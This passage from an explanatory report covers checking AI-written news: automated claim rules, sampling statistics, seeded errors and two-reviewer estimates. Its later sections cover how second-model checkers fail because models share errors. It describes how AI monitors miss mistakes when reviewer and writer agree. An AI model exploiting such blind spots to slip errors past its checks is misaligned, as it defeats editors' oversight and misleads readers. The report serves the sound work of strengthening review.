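Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, show how useful such rules can be. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared these with company documents. Before comparing two numbers, their program checked that both referred to the same company, period, units and accounting basis. A similar rule might have stopped AP's misleading comparison of Telaria's revenue.

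The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions and agreed with the program on 188. The program was weaker on statements about events after the period in question, which it tended to mark as unresolved because no document contradicted them.

The paper also went online with placeholders such as [X1] and [Y1] where some results of its manual audit belonged. A rule against publishing with unfilled fields would have caught them.

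Each rule is easy to write, but someone has to maintain it. If a rule raises too many false alarms, staff will learn to click past it. The newsroom should therefore record how often staff override each rule, and fix or remove the ones they usually override.

### Contracts with suppliers

Supplier content can go unchecked because the supplier and its customer each assume the other has checked it. A contract can prevent this by specifying who confirms that the people, books and quotations exist, and by requiring the supplier to send its sources with the copy. It can also require the supplier to warn every customer when it finds an error.

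There seems to be no published evidence on how well such terms work, and Sports Illustrated's experience suggests that a supplier's assurance is not enough, so the buyer should check a few items itself. If half the books in a long list are invented, a buyer who checks three at random will find no fakes only about one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppliers will probably charge more for proper checking, and a small newspaper may not have the bargaining power to demand it.

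Screening software is another option. In September 2026 Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, a tool that aims to stop publishers from running misleading AI-generated material (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Press Gazette was promoting its own product in the announcement. A tool like this could have usefully flagged *Heat Index*, but even proof that a person wrote the list would not show that the books were real.

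### What do 300 clean stories prove?

Suppose an editor checks 300 randomly chosen stories and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a run like this is:

(1 − p)^300

At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Higher rates make a clean run even less likely, so the editor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For any reasonably large number of clean stories, n, the general rule is:

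highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

At AP's 3,000 stories a quarter, a rate of 1% would mean 30 bad stories. To bring the limit down to three bad stories in 3,000, the editor would need 3,000 clean checks, which is a full quarter's output.

The rule assumes that the editor catches every error. If the editor catches only 60%, the 300 checks are equivalent to 180, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 180, or 1.7%, which would be 50 bad stories a quarter. If each check covered one claim rather than a whole story, the 1% limit applies to claims. An article with 20 claims and a 1% error rate per claim would have an 18% chance of at least one error, if errors occur independently (1 − 0.99^20).

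The calculation also applies only to stories like those in the sample. Suppose three of the 300 involved a stock split and all three were correct. A program that got 63% of split stories wrong would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time (0.37^3), so the sample provides almost no evidence about splits. The other 297 stories don't help, because they didn't use the part of the program that handles splits.

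Changing the software has a similar effect. If a newsroom updates its language model after checking 300 stories and finding no errors, it has not yet checked any from the new version. Some of the earlier evidence may still apply, but the formula doesn't measure how much. The same applies to a new data feed, a rewritten prompt or a supplier that quietly replaces its writers with AI.

### Triggers that bring review back

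Factories have the same problem with sampling. Many follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) sets rules for when an inspector should check more or less. The rules apply to a series of batches made by one producer with one process, and each different process needs separate inspection. The previous edition, ISO (1999), lists data, records and administrative procedures as possible uses, so the idea could plausibly apply to news.

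A newsroom could treat a day's stories from one template as a batch and reject the batch if a sample contains too many errors. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the factory triggers:

- If two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, inspection becomes stricter.
- Five passes in a row bring it back to normal.
- A long good record allows lighter inspection, which a single failure ends.
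- If five batches fail under the stricter regime, sampling stops.

For news, the last step should mean either going back to checking every story or stopping publication until someone has fixed the cause. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip whole batches after consistently good results, but only once the producer and product have qualified.

The numbers need some thought. Suppose an editor checks 20 stories a week and catches every error in them.

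| True error rate | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |

A trigger of one error would restore full review about one week in five even if the error rate had not changed. A trigger of two would seldom raise a false alarm, but it would miss a tenfold rise in errors in about four weeks out of ten. Checking more stories helps if the trigger rises too. With 40 stories a week and a trigger of three errors, false alarms would occur in fewer than one week in 100, and the tenfold rise would be missed in about 22% of weeks. A single serious error, such as naming the wrong person as a suspect, should be enough to restore full review.

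A newsroom should restore full review the day it starts using a new model or data feed, even if no error has been found. This requires keeping some trained reviewers available, which is expensive, and publishers will probably resist this cost most.

### Seeded errors

A trigger based on detected errors fails if the reviewers have stopped looking. One way to find out is to plant errors and count how many they catch. If an editor catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the same editor found 30 real errors over that period, the estimated total is:

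30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors got through. This estimate is rough, because 12 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of real errors, caught and missed, between 37 and 83. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Planting only misspelled names, which are easy to spot, would overstate the editor's catch rate.

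Airports routinely add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The planted images give screeners regular feedback and make threats less rare, which counters the low-prevalence effect. At many airports in Europe, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

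Screeners at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The two figures are not directly comparable, since undercover results also depend on the machines and on how people follow procedures. But some planted images may be too easy to recognise. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged that 34% looked wrong or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, and in 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

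The tests themselves can erode. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report on American airports by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites officials who said the planted test images had been off for an extended period at some airports because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results for the whole year, and the agency in charge had no process for checking that every airport had submitted results. The agency has since carried out GAO's recommendation to make airports report.

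GAO also describes tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that some of the local tests had not stayed secret. A newsroom would have the same problem if an editor who works beside the reviewers planted the errors.

Seeding errors carries an additional risk in publishing, because an error the reviewer misses could reach readers. To prevent this, the gate would have to restore the original text after the reviewer approves the altered version, and that step could fail. It would be safer to plant errors in practice articles that the system can't publish, as long as reviewers can't tell those articles from real ones.

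### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Another method needs no planted errors. Two editors check the same set of articles without seeing each other's notes. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and ten of these are the same. The second editor therefore found ten of the first editor's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second editor's 15 errors are half of the total, there are 30:

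(20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Together the editors found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives a direct formula for the errors that both missed, with the same result:

(20 − 10) × (15 − 10) ÷ 10 = 5

The mathematician George Pólya published this method in the 1970s. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the two readers work independently. With only 30 errors, the proof gives no useful guarantee, and chance alone could easily shift the estimate by four in either direction.

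The method has two main assumptions. The first is that one editor's finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, which is why they can't share notes. The second is that a given editor is equally likely to find every error. Real errors vary in difficulty, and *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, from the volunteer book-digitising project Distributed Proofreaders, points out that the formula then underestimates the total. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models with a fixed catch rate can be "extremely misleading" for this reason.

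For example, suppose 100 errors consist of 50 simple slips and 50 misunderstandings of the rules, and each editor catches them at the rates in Beck's experiment, 82% and 31%. Each finds about 56 errors, including about 38 that the other also finds. The formula estimates a total of 83 errors, 17 too few. Errors that neither editor could notice would not affect the estimate.

Having two editors check the same content takes twice as much work, so it suits a monthly sample better than daily review. The resulting estimate of total errors is most useful as a minimum. If the two editors' lists of errors barely overlap, there are probably many errors that neither found.

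### Can a second AI replace the reviewer?

Some people think that protecting item-by-item human review is a mistake, and that software should check everything while people check samples. They have good reasons. Software checks the 400th story the same way as the first, it is cheap, and the human reviewers it would replace often do badly. In Biro's experiment, most of the physicians missed errors in AI drafts that they could have corrected.

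In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, describes having an AI agent investigate 82 photographs from social media overnight. The agent did the slow research, and he judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". Caulfield, who knew the subject, still reviewed all 82 himself.

A second model may be a less independent reviewer than a second person. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

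Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer systems. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. Multiplying by 7.7 gives:

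0.08 × 0.08 × 7.7 = 4.9%

So of every eight errors one model makes, the other repeats about five and can catch only three. Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that a group is worth:

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five smaller models by giving each model two kinds of instructions. With a correlation of 0.206, the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models, with a correlation of 0.56, were equivalent to 1.4. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed group of 11.

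Using a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models tended to go wrong in the same places.

An AI checker can also look more accurate than it is. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time. But a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly.

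Choi and colleagues tested whether an AI judge reduces the number of answers people must check to estimate a model's accuracy. It did so for only six of 56 pairs of models, and for none on a harder test with images. They also simulated human checks of 200 of GPT-5.5's answers by looking them up in the answer key. When they sampled proportionally from groups of answers with different levels of stated confidence, the estimate was typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth. These results support the rival view's case for sampling but not its case for letting a second model measure the error rate.

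The models in these experiments mostly judged answers without a source to check against, so a newsroom checker that has the article's source should do better. Still, when the Washington Post had a second model compare its podcast scripts with its own articles, invented quotations got through. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that such errors are hard to notice because nothing is flagged when two models agree, even if both are wrong. The paper pairs each claim with its opposite, so that a model that accepts both must have made a mistake. A newsroom could easily do the same by asking whether a team lost five games and then whether it did not. This would catch a checker that contradicts itself, but it would miss wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

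Automatic checks work better for reducing human review than for replacing it. Luo's average memo had about 54 claims. The checking program contradicted fewer than one and could not resolve about four. A reviewer who started with those five claims, at two minutes each, would need ten minutes instead of almost two hours. The program only partly confirmed about 19 others, and checking those too would bring the total to about 48 minutes. The reviewer should also check a few claims that the program accepted, because it will accept errors that it shares with the writing model.

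Sampling can reasonably replace full review for template stories with clean data, where faults repeat and a rule can catch them. It works poorly when a language model writes about a named person's crimes or a patient's medicine, because the next invented detail may not resemble the last one and may cause harm before anyone checks a sample.
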